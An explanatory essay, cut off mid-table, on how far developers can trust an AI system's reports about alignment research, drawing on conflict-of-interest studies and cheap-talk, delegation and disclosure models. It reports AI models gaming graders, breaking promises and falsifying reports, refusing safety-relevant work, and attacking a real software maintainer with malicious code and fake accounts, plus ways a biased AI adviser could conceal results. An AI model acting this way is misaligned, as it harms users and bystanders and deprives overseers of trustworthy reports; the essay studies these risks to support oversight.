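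An expert's interest in a conclusion weakens their testimony for it, because it makes them more likely to assert the conclusion even when it is false. Suppose a neutral reviewer approves 90% of safe training methods and 10% of unsafe ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that a method is safe by nine. A reviewer who wants the method released might approve 99% of safe methods and 60% of unsafe ones. This reviewer's approval multiplies the odds by less than two, though their objection would be strong evidence that the method is unsafe.

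Goldman's example is Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose both groups examined equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were all correct. Then 38 drugs in every 100 deserved criticism, and the company-funded studies criticised at most five of them. Learning that a company-funded study had not criticised a drug would lower the chance that the drug deserved criticism only from 38% to about 35%.

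The gap could exist even if no one wrote a false report, since companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs or left unwelcome results unpublished. A reader has good reason to discount company-funded studies as a group, but still doesn't know which of them are misleading.

### Lies, sincere bias and the bias of a whole field

An expert with something to gain may lie, but Goldman points out that interests can also distort what an expert sincerely believes. For example, a witness who regularly testifies for defendants in civil suits has an economic reason to testify strongly in the current trial, because her future work depends on it, yet she may believe everything she says.

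Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reviews research suggesting that unintentional bias is more common than deliberate corruption, although most people think of corruption first. Many people accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. The distinction between bias and corruption matters because the threat of punishment may deter an expert from lying, but a biased expert who believes the claim will repeat it under oath.

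Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because they are harder for a novice to see. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. A field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect some kinds of evidence, or to see why they matter. Asking more members of the field does not help, since they share the bias. If the developers consulted researchers at a rival AI company, for instance, those researchers would share the developers' stake in the view that such systems can be made safe.

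### When the adviser admits the conflict

A common remedy is to make advisers disclose their interests so that listeners can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave listeners worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 student participants estimated the value of six jars of coins. Some were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high, and in one of these the estimators saw a note disclosing this incentive in large bold type under the suggestion.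 The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
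| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Listeners seem to have discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for it. Their errors grew significantly, while the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain acknowledges that the experiment was flawed. People tended to underestimate the jars, so a listener who sensibly discounted inflated advice often moved away from the truth. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) therefore used house prices, which people could judge better. According to the dissertation, 261 people took part, each listener kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The four houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000.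 Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 if they did not disclose this and $255,394 if they did. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but they still earned less.

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because the disclosure makes the exaggeration feel fair. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report mixed evidence for the first explanation, since some advisers became more restrained after disclosure. They report stronger evidence for the second, since people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

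Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two rolls of a die, and some of them would win a prize only if the listener chose the much worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of listeners took it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% took it if the adviser had disclosed it. Listeners trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but felt uncomfortable refusing it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. They followed bad advice less often when they could choose in private or had time to think.

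Developers are unlikely to worry about insulting an AI system, so this pressure should affect them less. But they may still find it hard to ignore a number they have read. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the suggestion to push their estimate up or down had no significant effect.

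Other evidence on disclosure is more mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) notes that some laboratory experiments find benefits, but argues that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors have also had varied effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites one study in which a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug, and another in which a federal law barely changed average payments but led companies to pay larger amounts to fewer doctors.

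Loewenstein and colleagues also point out that to discount advice by the right amount, a listener needs a mental model of how a conflict of interest affects the adviser. With such a model, the listener could still learn something from an adviser of known bias. People can often build one for another person. They can guess from the roles that Guerrero's salesperson wants a sale and his political candidate wants a vote. Pay and career prospects suggest what an expert wants, and listeners know from their own experience how wanting something can bias a judgement. An AI researcher has no salary or career, and nobody knows how far its psychology resembles ours. Its equivalent of an interest is anything that makes it more likely to report a conclusion whether or not the conclusion is true. Such a bias could come from the company that built it, habits its training rewarded, or aims nobody chose.

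### The developer's commercial interest

A company that has spent heavily on a new model gains from a report that the model is safe to sell. The AI system that writes the report gets no share of the revenue, but advisers can serve an employer's interest even when they don't directly benefit. Cain gives the example of stock analysts whose investment banks were seeking business from the companies they rated. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy".

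A company could unintentionally pass its interest on to an AI system, because it chooses the training data and the graders and decides which version of the system to keep. If it tries several versions and keeps the one whose reports most often allow projects to go ahead, it may be selecting for a tendency to reassure.

Training can make a model favour its developer. In one part of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please OpenAI's leadership. They collected examples of the model following instructions to act on leadership's behalf, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instructions, and trained the model on the result. In later programming tests, it tended to follow leadership's preferences over those of users or the grader. This does not show that any company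 has done the same to a model it uses for research. Companies also stand to lose from releasing a dangerous model, so their interests are mixed. But outsiders can suspect this bias more easily than an AI researcher's other possible biases, because it starts with people who have ordinary motives.

### Habits that training rewards

Training can reward habits such as sycophancy. Developers who tell an AI system that they hope to use the new method next month reveal which answer they would welcome. They could check for sycophancy by giving one copy of the system a hopeful request and another a sceptical one, then comparing the reports.

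A system that works alone for weeks may aim less to please the user than to score well. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may be guided by what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but think about graders during tasks that resemble its training. They call the second tendency reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

The study examined four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved from early to late in a single training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Its purpose was to improve the model's abilities, and it included no safety training, so these were not the versions the public used.

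The experimenters tested whether a model was following the grader or the users it was meant to serve by giving copies of each version opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents from a world in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had been taught the grader preferred, the belief about the grader must have caused the difference.

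The model's beliefs about what the grader liked and what users liked had to conflict, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them and adopt the style to help users. The documents never described how AI systems behaved, because the model might have imitated the descriptions. The experimenters also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

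They repeated this for three matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws. This required 36 trained copies of each of the four versions. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Results changed much less across versions when the conflict was between two of the other authorities. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

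Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. They made some copies of the model believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and made other copies believe the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a task that was harder to finish without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
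|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. In one case, it recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, but it reasoned that the grader would still fail it if the code did not work, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could succeed by falsifying a report to a regulator.

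Models that have learned to cheat seem especially sensitive to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to pass by altering the tests. When Højmark and colleagues gave this copy opposite beliefs about list-building style, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

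The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, which are very different from weeks of alignment research. The method can also give misleading results. The experimenters trained one model to please users, but on three of four tests it still appeared to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because the original model already did. They also had to adjust the documents many times before the beliefs affected behaviour, so a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents had not instilled the beliefs.

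Even so, the promise-keeping results are a reason for caution about safety tests. A late version of o3 that believed the grader wanted honesty would have looked honest in 91% of trials. Punishing the remaining lies might teach such a model more about what graders check instead of making it value honesty.

### Aims that nobody chose

A model may also seek its grader's approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake, but their test cannot tell the two apart, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards while it is watching. The two would act differently once graders no longer had any power over them.

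There is little direct evidence that current models have hidden goals of this kind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety-relevant work. Presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted that, but researchers can at least see when a model refuses, while they might miss a slanted conclusion.

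The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran those tests, later saw more serious behaviour. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in hacking a simulated network to retrieve protected data. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

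The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

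With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 edits. After the experimenters added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But the mismatch was clear in just three models when the experimenters asked only whether the maintainer was real.

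Mythos 5 also concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI programming assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, though they lacked the training details to confirm it. It resembles the sincere bias of Goldman's expert witness. Developers could check whether the mistakes in a research report all favour the new method, since unbiased mistakes should sometimes make it look worse than it is.

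### What stated values are worth

When a colleague says that faking data is wrong, we often take this as some evidence that they will not do it. The AISI experiments show how weak such evidence can be for an AI system. As the edits accumulated, Mythos 5 changed its answer about whether the attack was harmful, but the rate of attacks stayed the same, so its answer did not predict its behavior in that setting.

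People also fail to live up to what they say, but here the mismatch was between copies of one model that had the same information, some answering a question and others carrying out a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, an interview is a poor way to find out how an AI researcher will behave after three weeks of failed experiments. The AI's answers can still show that it understands which actions are harmful, and an alarming answer would be a good reason not to use it.

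Behaviour in tests is better evidence, unless the model recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

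Developers have an advantage over people who rely on human experts because they can compare copies of the same expert. Friedberg and colleagues could not be sure how much of the gap came from funding, since different people had conducted the studies they compared, on different drugs. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing copies of one model that differed only in what they had learned about the grader and its rival. Developers could use the same method to test whether their AI researcher's conclusions depend on what it has learned about the company's preferences.

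## What advice reveals when the adviser wants something else

Suppose the developers make these comparisons and learn exactly how far their AI researcher leans towards favourable conclusions. Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) explains why subtracting that bias from its reports fails when the adviser knows the listener will do it. The model covers what economists call cheap talk, meaning advice that takes no effort to give and that the listener cannot verify. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) places AI output in this category when users make little attempt to check it or trace its sources. A long, careful report from a person is at least a sign of effort, but an AI system can produce one with almost none.

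### Why the adviser has to be vague

The adviser knows a number *m*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener, who doesn't know *m*, hears the adviser's message and then picks a number *y*. The listener loses (*y* − *m*)², and so wants *y* to equal *m*. The adviser loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)², and so wants *y* to be higher than *m* by *b*, the bias. Both know this setup, including the size of *b*.

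Here *m* could be the amount of freedom that the new model can safely have, from none to complete, and *y* the amount the developers give it. If *b* is 0.05, the AI researcher wants them to give the model slightly more freedom than it can safely have.

Exact honesty cannot last. If the developers took every report at face value, the system would report 0.45 when *m* was 0.40, and if they then subtracted 0.05, it would report 0.50. Ottaviani (2000) gives the general argument in *The Economics of Advice*. If the listener could work out *m* exactly from each message, the adviser could get precisely the decision it wanted by sending the message for *m* + *b*, so it would have no reason to send the message for *m*.

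Vague messages can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the system can say only "low", "middle" or "high", and the developers respond to each with the midpoint of the range it covers. The system would benefit from a response 0.05 higher, but the next message up would raise the response by much more than that, so the system is usually better off telling the truth.

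But the ranges cannot all be the same width. If each covered a third of the scale, the developers would choose 0.17 after "low" and 0.50 after "middle". When *m* was 0.32, the system's preferred choice would be 0.37, which is closer to 0.50 than to 0.17, so it would report "middle" even though *m* was in the low range. The lower range has to be narrower than the one above it to remove this incentive.

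The widths follow from the adviser's position at a boundary *t* between two ranges. There it must be indifferent between the two messages, so the decision it wants, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has width *v* and the upper one width *w*, the midpoints are *t* − *v*/2 and *t* + *w*/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (*w* − *v*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives *w* = *v* + 4*b*. Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges, these increases add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1 with something left over for the first range. So *N* distinct messages are possible only if

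2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the system can send at most three. The three intervals have widths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. The developers choose 1/15 (about 0.067) after "low", 0.3 after "middle" and 11/15 (about 0.733) after "high". At the first boundary, the system's preferred choice is 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.3. At the second, it is 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.3 and 0.733. The system is therefore indifferent at each boundary, and everywhere else it prefers the true message.

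For two messages, the condition is 4*b* < 1. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing, even though both sides still agree that *y* should be higher when *m* is higher.

This vagueness hurts the adviser too. At *b* = 0.05 its expected loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could bind itself to report *m* exactly. Three messages is the best case, and the two sides could also settle on two, or on none, with the adviser talking at random and the listener ignoring it. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns *m*, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most messages. But *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) warns that they may get stuck in an uninformative one, because neither can escape it alone.

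Advice is also more precise when it goes against the adviser's interest. "Low" narrows *m* to a range of 0.13, while "high" leaves a range of 0.53. If an AI researcher that leans towards reassurance behaved like this adviser, its developers would learn more from a warning than from an equally confident all-clear.

### Handing over the decision

The listener could instead let the adviser choose *y*. The adviser would choose *m* + *b*, so the listener would always lose *b*². Dessein finds in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that delegation is better than listening if the listener knows the bias and it is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Ottaviani shows that, in Crawford and Sobel's example, delegation is better whenever the adviser can convey any information.

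| Bias *b* | Messages possible | Expected loss from listening | From delegating | From delegating with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

A listener who ignores the adviser does best to choose 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. At *b* = 0.05, listening reduces this to 0.016 and delegating to 0.0025. A delegated decision uses everything the adviser knows but is slightly wrong each time, while the listener's own decision is right on average but based on much less information. The loss from listening is roughly *b*/3 and the loss from delegating is *b*², so reducing the bias to a tenth reduces the first loss to about a tenth and the second to a hundredth.

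When the bias is between 0.25 and about 0.29, the listener has no reason to believe anything the adviser says, but she still does better by letting it decide than by ignoring it.

The last column of the table shows Holmström's improvement on full delegation, in which the listener rules out some decisions beforehand. Here the best rule is to let the adviser choose any *y* up to 1 − *b*. This limit matters little when the bias is small, but at *b* = 0.30 it makes delegation better than ignoring the adviser, while full delegation is worse.

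All this depends on the listener not changing the adviser's decision. If she sees the adviser choose 0.45 and corrects it to 0.40, the adviser will expect the correction and choose 0.50 next time, and they are back to cheap talk. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually makes the listener worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A company that lets an AI system run a research project but routinely adjusts its conclusions for bias has not really delegated, and according to the model it may get the worse of the two arrangements. A limit fixed in advance, like Holmström's, does not have this drawback.

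An adviser may also be mistaken. Ottaviani extends the model to an adviser who knows *m* with probability *t*, otherwise has a worthless signal, and cannot tell which. Delegation still beats informative cheap talk. But at *b* = 0.05, a listener who delegates to an adviser who is right 90% of the time has a loss of about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the adviser is always right. The mistakes add about six times as much to the loss as the bias does. If the listener kept the decision and only heard the same adviser's advice, the loss would be about 0.030.

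### When the listener does not know the bias

Models like Dessein's assume that the listener knows what the adviser wants. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI. Uncertainty about the adviser's bias can make the advice more informative.

Ottaviani considers an adviser who is equally likely to want *y* too high by *b* or too low by *b*. If *b* = 0.05 and the adviser recommends 0.6, the true *m* is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65, so the listener can do no better than choose 0.6. Either kind of adviser therefore gets what it wants without exaggerating. The listener departs from the advice only near the ends of the scale, because she never chooses less than *b* or more than 1 − *b*. Her expected loss is 0.0023, about a seventh of what it would be if she knew which way the adviser leaned. Listening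 is now slightly better than full delegation and exactly as good as delegation with the best limits. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication breakdown*, also find that uncertainty about the bias can make it better to ask for advice and keep the decision.

*When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) shows that both sides can be better off if the adviser does not have to reveal its bias. In Cain's experiments, disclosure backfired because advisers exaggerated and listeners did not discount the advice enough. Li and Madarasz's listeners discount the advice correctly, so disclosure can do harm even when everyone reasons perfectly.

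Ottaviani's result shouldn't give the developers much comfort, because it needs biases that cancel out, and most of their suspicions are that the report is too favourable. He cites work by Morgan and Stocken on an adviser who is either unbiased or biased upwards. Such an adviser cannot reveal everything, because even an unbiased one comes under suspicion when recommending a high number.

Uncertainty about the size of the bias also increases the expected loss from delegating, because that loss depends on the average of *b*², not the average bias. Suppose an AI researcher has a 90% chance of having no bias and a 10% chance of having a bias of 0.5. Its average bias is 0.05, as before, but the expected loss from delegating to it is 0.025, ten times the loss from delegating to an adviser with a known bias of 0.05. It is also greater than the expected loss from only listening to that adviser.

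### A small chance of a very bad adviser

If the adviser might be hostile, the result depends on how much damage a single decision can do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the adviser wants to hurt the listener and will choose whichever end of the scale is further from *m*, giving her an average loss of 0.58. If the adviser otherwise has a bias of 0.05, her expected loss from delegating rises from 0.0025 to 0.0083. Delegating is still better than listening, because a hostile adviser can also lie to her, and her expected loss would be about 0.02 if she kept responding to the three messages as before.

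It survives because the scale stops at 0 and 1, so the listener can lose at most 1 from any decision. If a hostile adviser could instead cause a loss of 10, the expected loss from delegating would be 0.10, and she would do better to ignore the adviser. If the loss could be 1,000, even a one in 10,000 chance that the adviser is hostile would be too high. A failed experiment fits the original scale fairly well, because the developers lose some computing time and can run it again. Releasing a model that deceives people may be irreversible, and for that decision the comparison between *b*² and *b*/3 is almost irrelevant.

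In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an AI that is either fully on its user's side or fully against them. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats wrongly. The hospital gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This agrees with the known total of 40%, so the hospital cannot detect the lie. It treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. Treating nobody would give it 0, so in this case it should use the AI only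 if the chance that the AI is hostile is below 40%.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of the population needs treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1% of people, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. The limit also reduces how much good a helpful AI can do. Similarly, developers could apply an AI researcher's conclusions to a few small experimental models before applying any to a model the public will use. This only works for decisions that can be divided up, and a method that goes into a company's main model affects all its users at once.

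The conflict may also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on such a conflict. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, project C paid the worker 120 and the manager 10, while project B paid each 80. A manager who delegates should let the worker choose freely if the chance of the fourth situation is below 30%, but rule out project C if it is between 30% and about 48%.

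Those thresholds depend on the manager still receiving 10 when the worker betrays her. If she instead lost 1,000 from project C in the fourth situation, she should rule out project C unless the chance of that situation was below about 3%, even though the project is the best choice for both of them in one of the other three.

The participants who played workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and distorted it when they conflicted, so a worker's honesty in the first three situations was a poor guide to the fourth. Managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, though their choice between listening and delegating showed no clear pattern. Like the workers, an AI researcher could report accurately on hundreds of routine experiments, where nothing it has learned to want is at stake, and less accurately on whether its successor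 is safe.

In a related result, Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person would be willing to let an AI make any decision that might arise only if its values matched theirs almost perfectly. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense even if the AI's values differ considerably, provided it is good enough at that kind. They also note that a capable AI may face different decisions than a person would, because it has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. Developers therefore cannot estimate how much they might lose by delegating just by asking how the AI would handle their own current choices.

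### What language models do in the adviser's position

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's role. They told each model the true number, the bias (which ranged from 0 to 0.12) and what each side wanted, and asked it to send the listener one short message.

The models' reports were specific, and typically equalled the true number plus the bias, *m* + *b*. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or telling them that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

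When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges to use, the more capable ones could produce the vague messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash named one of the correct ranges in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models that were not trained to reason before answering almost never did. The formula is a textbook result, so the better models may have reproduced it from their training data instead of deriving it.

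Adding *b* is the best strategy against a listener who takes every number literally. Ottaviani considers the case where only some listeners are this naive. If half are, the adviser should add 2*b*, misleading the naive half further to make up for the careful half, who see through the exaggeration. At *b* = 0.05, a naive listener then loses 0.01, four times as much as if everyone were naive, and a careful one loses nothing. This may partly explain why Cain's advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure.

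The listener in the language-model experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned from other messages how reports related to the true number. It removed the constant exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Being vague would have left them worse off, so, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, the results do not show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them. The experiment also did not require the models to care about the outcome, because they had read their bias in a prompt rather than acquired it in training.

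In laboratory experiments, people giving advice often reveal more than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows that when the adviser is an algorithm that learns by trial and error, payoffs can be higher than in the model's best equilibrium, even if the two sides want different things. The model describes an adviser who exploits every opportunity to serve its own interests, and there is little evidence that current AI systems do this. But the developers are asking for advice partly to learn whether such a system is possible, so they can't assume the answer when they read the report.

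### What carries over to an AI researcher

Crawford and Sobel's condition depends on the adviser's bias but not on its ability. Their adviser knows *m* perfectly, yet at *b* = 0.05 it can convey only three messages. In Ottaviani's version, where the adviser makes mistakes, better knowledge helps, but only up to this limit. If the same holds for AI researchers, and a company makes its system much better at alignment research without bringing the system's aims closer to the developers', the company will eventually stop learning more from the system's unverified reports, however much the system discovers.

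A precise figure from a strategic adviser is also no more informative than the range the adviser could credibly have given. If an AI researcher reports a 0.3% chance that the successor is deceptive, the decimal point adds nothing unless the developers can check how the system arrived at the figure or know its bias well. The language models in the experiment gave six-digit numbers that a listener could correct only by knowing how much to subtract. A report of 0.70 could come from a system with a bias of 0.05 and an actual estimate of 0.65, or from one with a bias of 0.30 and an actual estimate of 0.40.

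The model also fits alignment research poorly in other ways. A research report contains far more than one number, and parts of it can be checked. The developers also know something about the subject, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention such knowledge as one reason why listening to an adviser may work better than delegating the decision. The adviser in the model speaks once, has no rival and can prove nothing. In practice, evidence, repeated dealings and competing advisers can all make advice more informative.

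Developers should be most cautious about applying the argument for delegation. An AI system doing research might reasonably choose its own experiments, within limits set beforehand, if a bad choice wastes a week and its bias on such questions is probably small. But a wrong decision about whether to release its successor could do enormous harm, and the developers have been unable to measure the system's bias on that question.

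## Selected evidence, built-up credibility and rival advisers

Crawford and Sobel's adviser has to be vague because it cannot prove anything it reports. An AI researcher can attach logs, code and results for its developers to inspect, though it may leave some out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) worked out what a listener should infer when an adviser can hide facts but cannot falsify them.

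### When silence gives the answer away

In Milgrom's model, the adviser is a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them or describe them as vaguely as he likes, but a product demonstration or truth-in-advertising laws stop him from saying anything false. The buyer orders more if she thinks the product is better. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything that matters to her decision, and notes that Grossman made essentially the same argument in 1980.

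Suppose the AI system has tested its training method and obtained a safety score, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. It wants the developers to think the score is as high as possible. If it never revealed the score, they would assume 50. But it would do better to reveal any score above 50, so the developers would take silence to mean a score below 50, or 25 on average. It would then reveal any score above 25, and they would take silence to mean 12.5 on average. This continues until the system has no reason to hide any score above zero. Economists call this process unravelling. Vague claims unravel too, since a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard can infer that it does not exceed it by much.

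For this, the developers only need to know the direction of the adviser's bias, not its size, and the adviser does not have to be honest. But Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is concealing something, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a buyer who cannot tell how much data the salesman has, but did not pursue it.

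If the AI system may never have run the test, its silence has an innocent explanation, and a system with a bad score can hide behind it. Let *p* be the probability that it has a score, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The system hides any score below a cut-off *t*, which must equal the average score the developers expect when they hear nothing. They expect 0.5 if there was no test and *t*/2 if the system is hiding a result, so

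*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*],

which gives *t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)]/*p*. On the original scale, the system hides scores below 41 if the developers think it equally likely that it has a score or not. It hides scores below 24 if they are 90% sure that it has one, and below 9 even if they are 99% sure.

Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. An AI researcher that has run thousands of experiments must also choose which results to report. If 1,000 experiments have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the twentieth best will be around 98. A mediocre method would therefore produce about twenty results of 98 or more in 1,000 attempts, but twenty such results would be remarkable if the system had made only twenty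 attempts.

Developers can account for this selection only if they know how many experiments the system started. They need a complete list, including abandoned experiments, that the system cannot edit. They can then treat any missing result as a bad one.

### Choosing which test to run

A complete list of experiments offers less protection if the system can guess the results in advance and runs only the experiments likely to help its case. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an adviser can gain by choosing which test to run, even if it must report the result in full.

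Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and the law requires him to report all the results.

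The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge works out that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Total convictions | Judge's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
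| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
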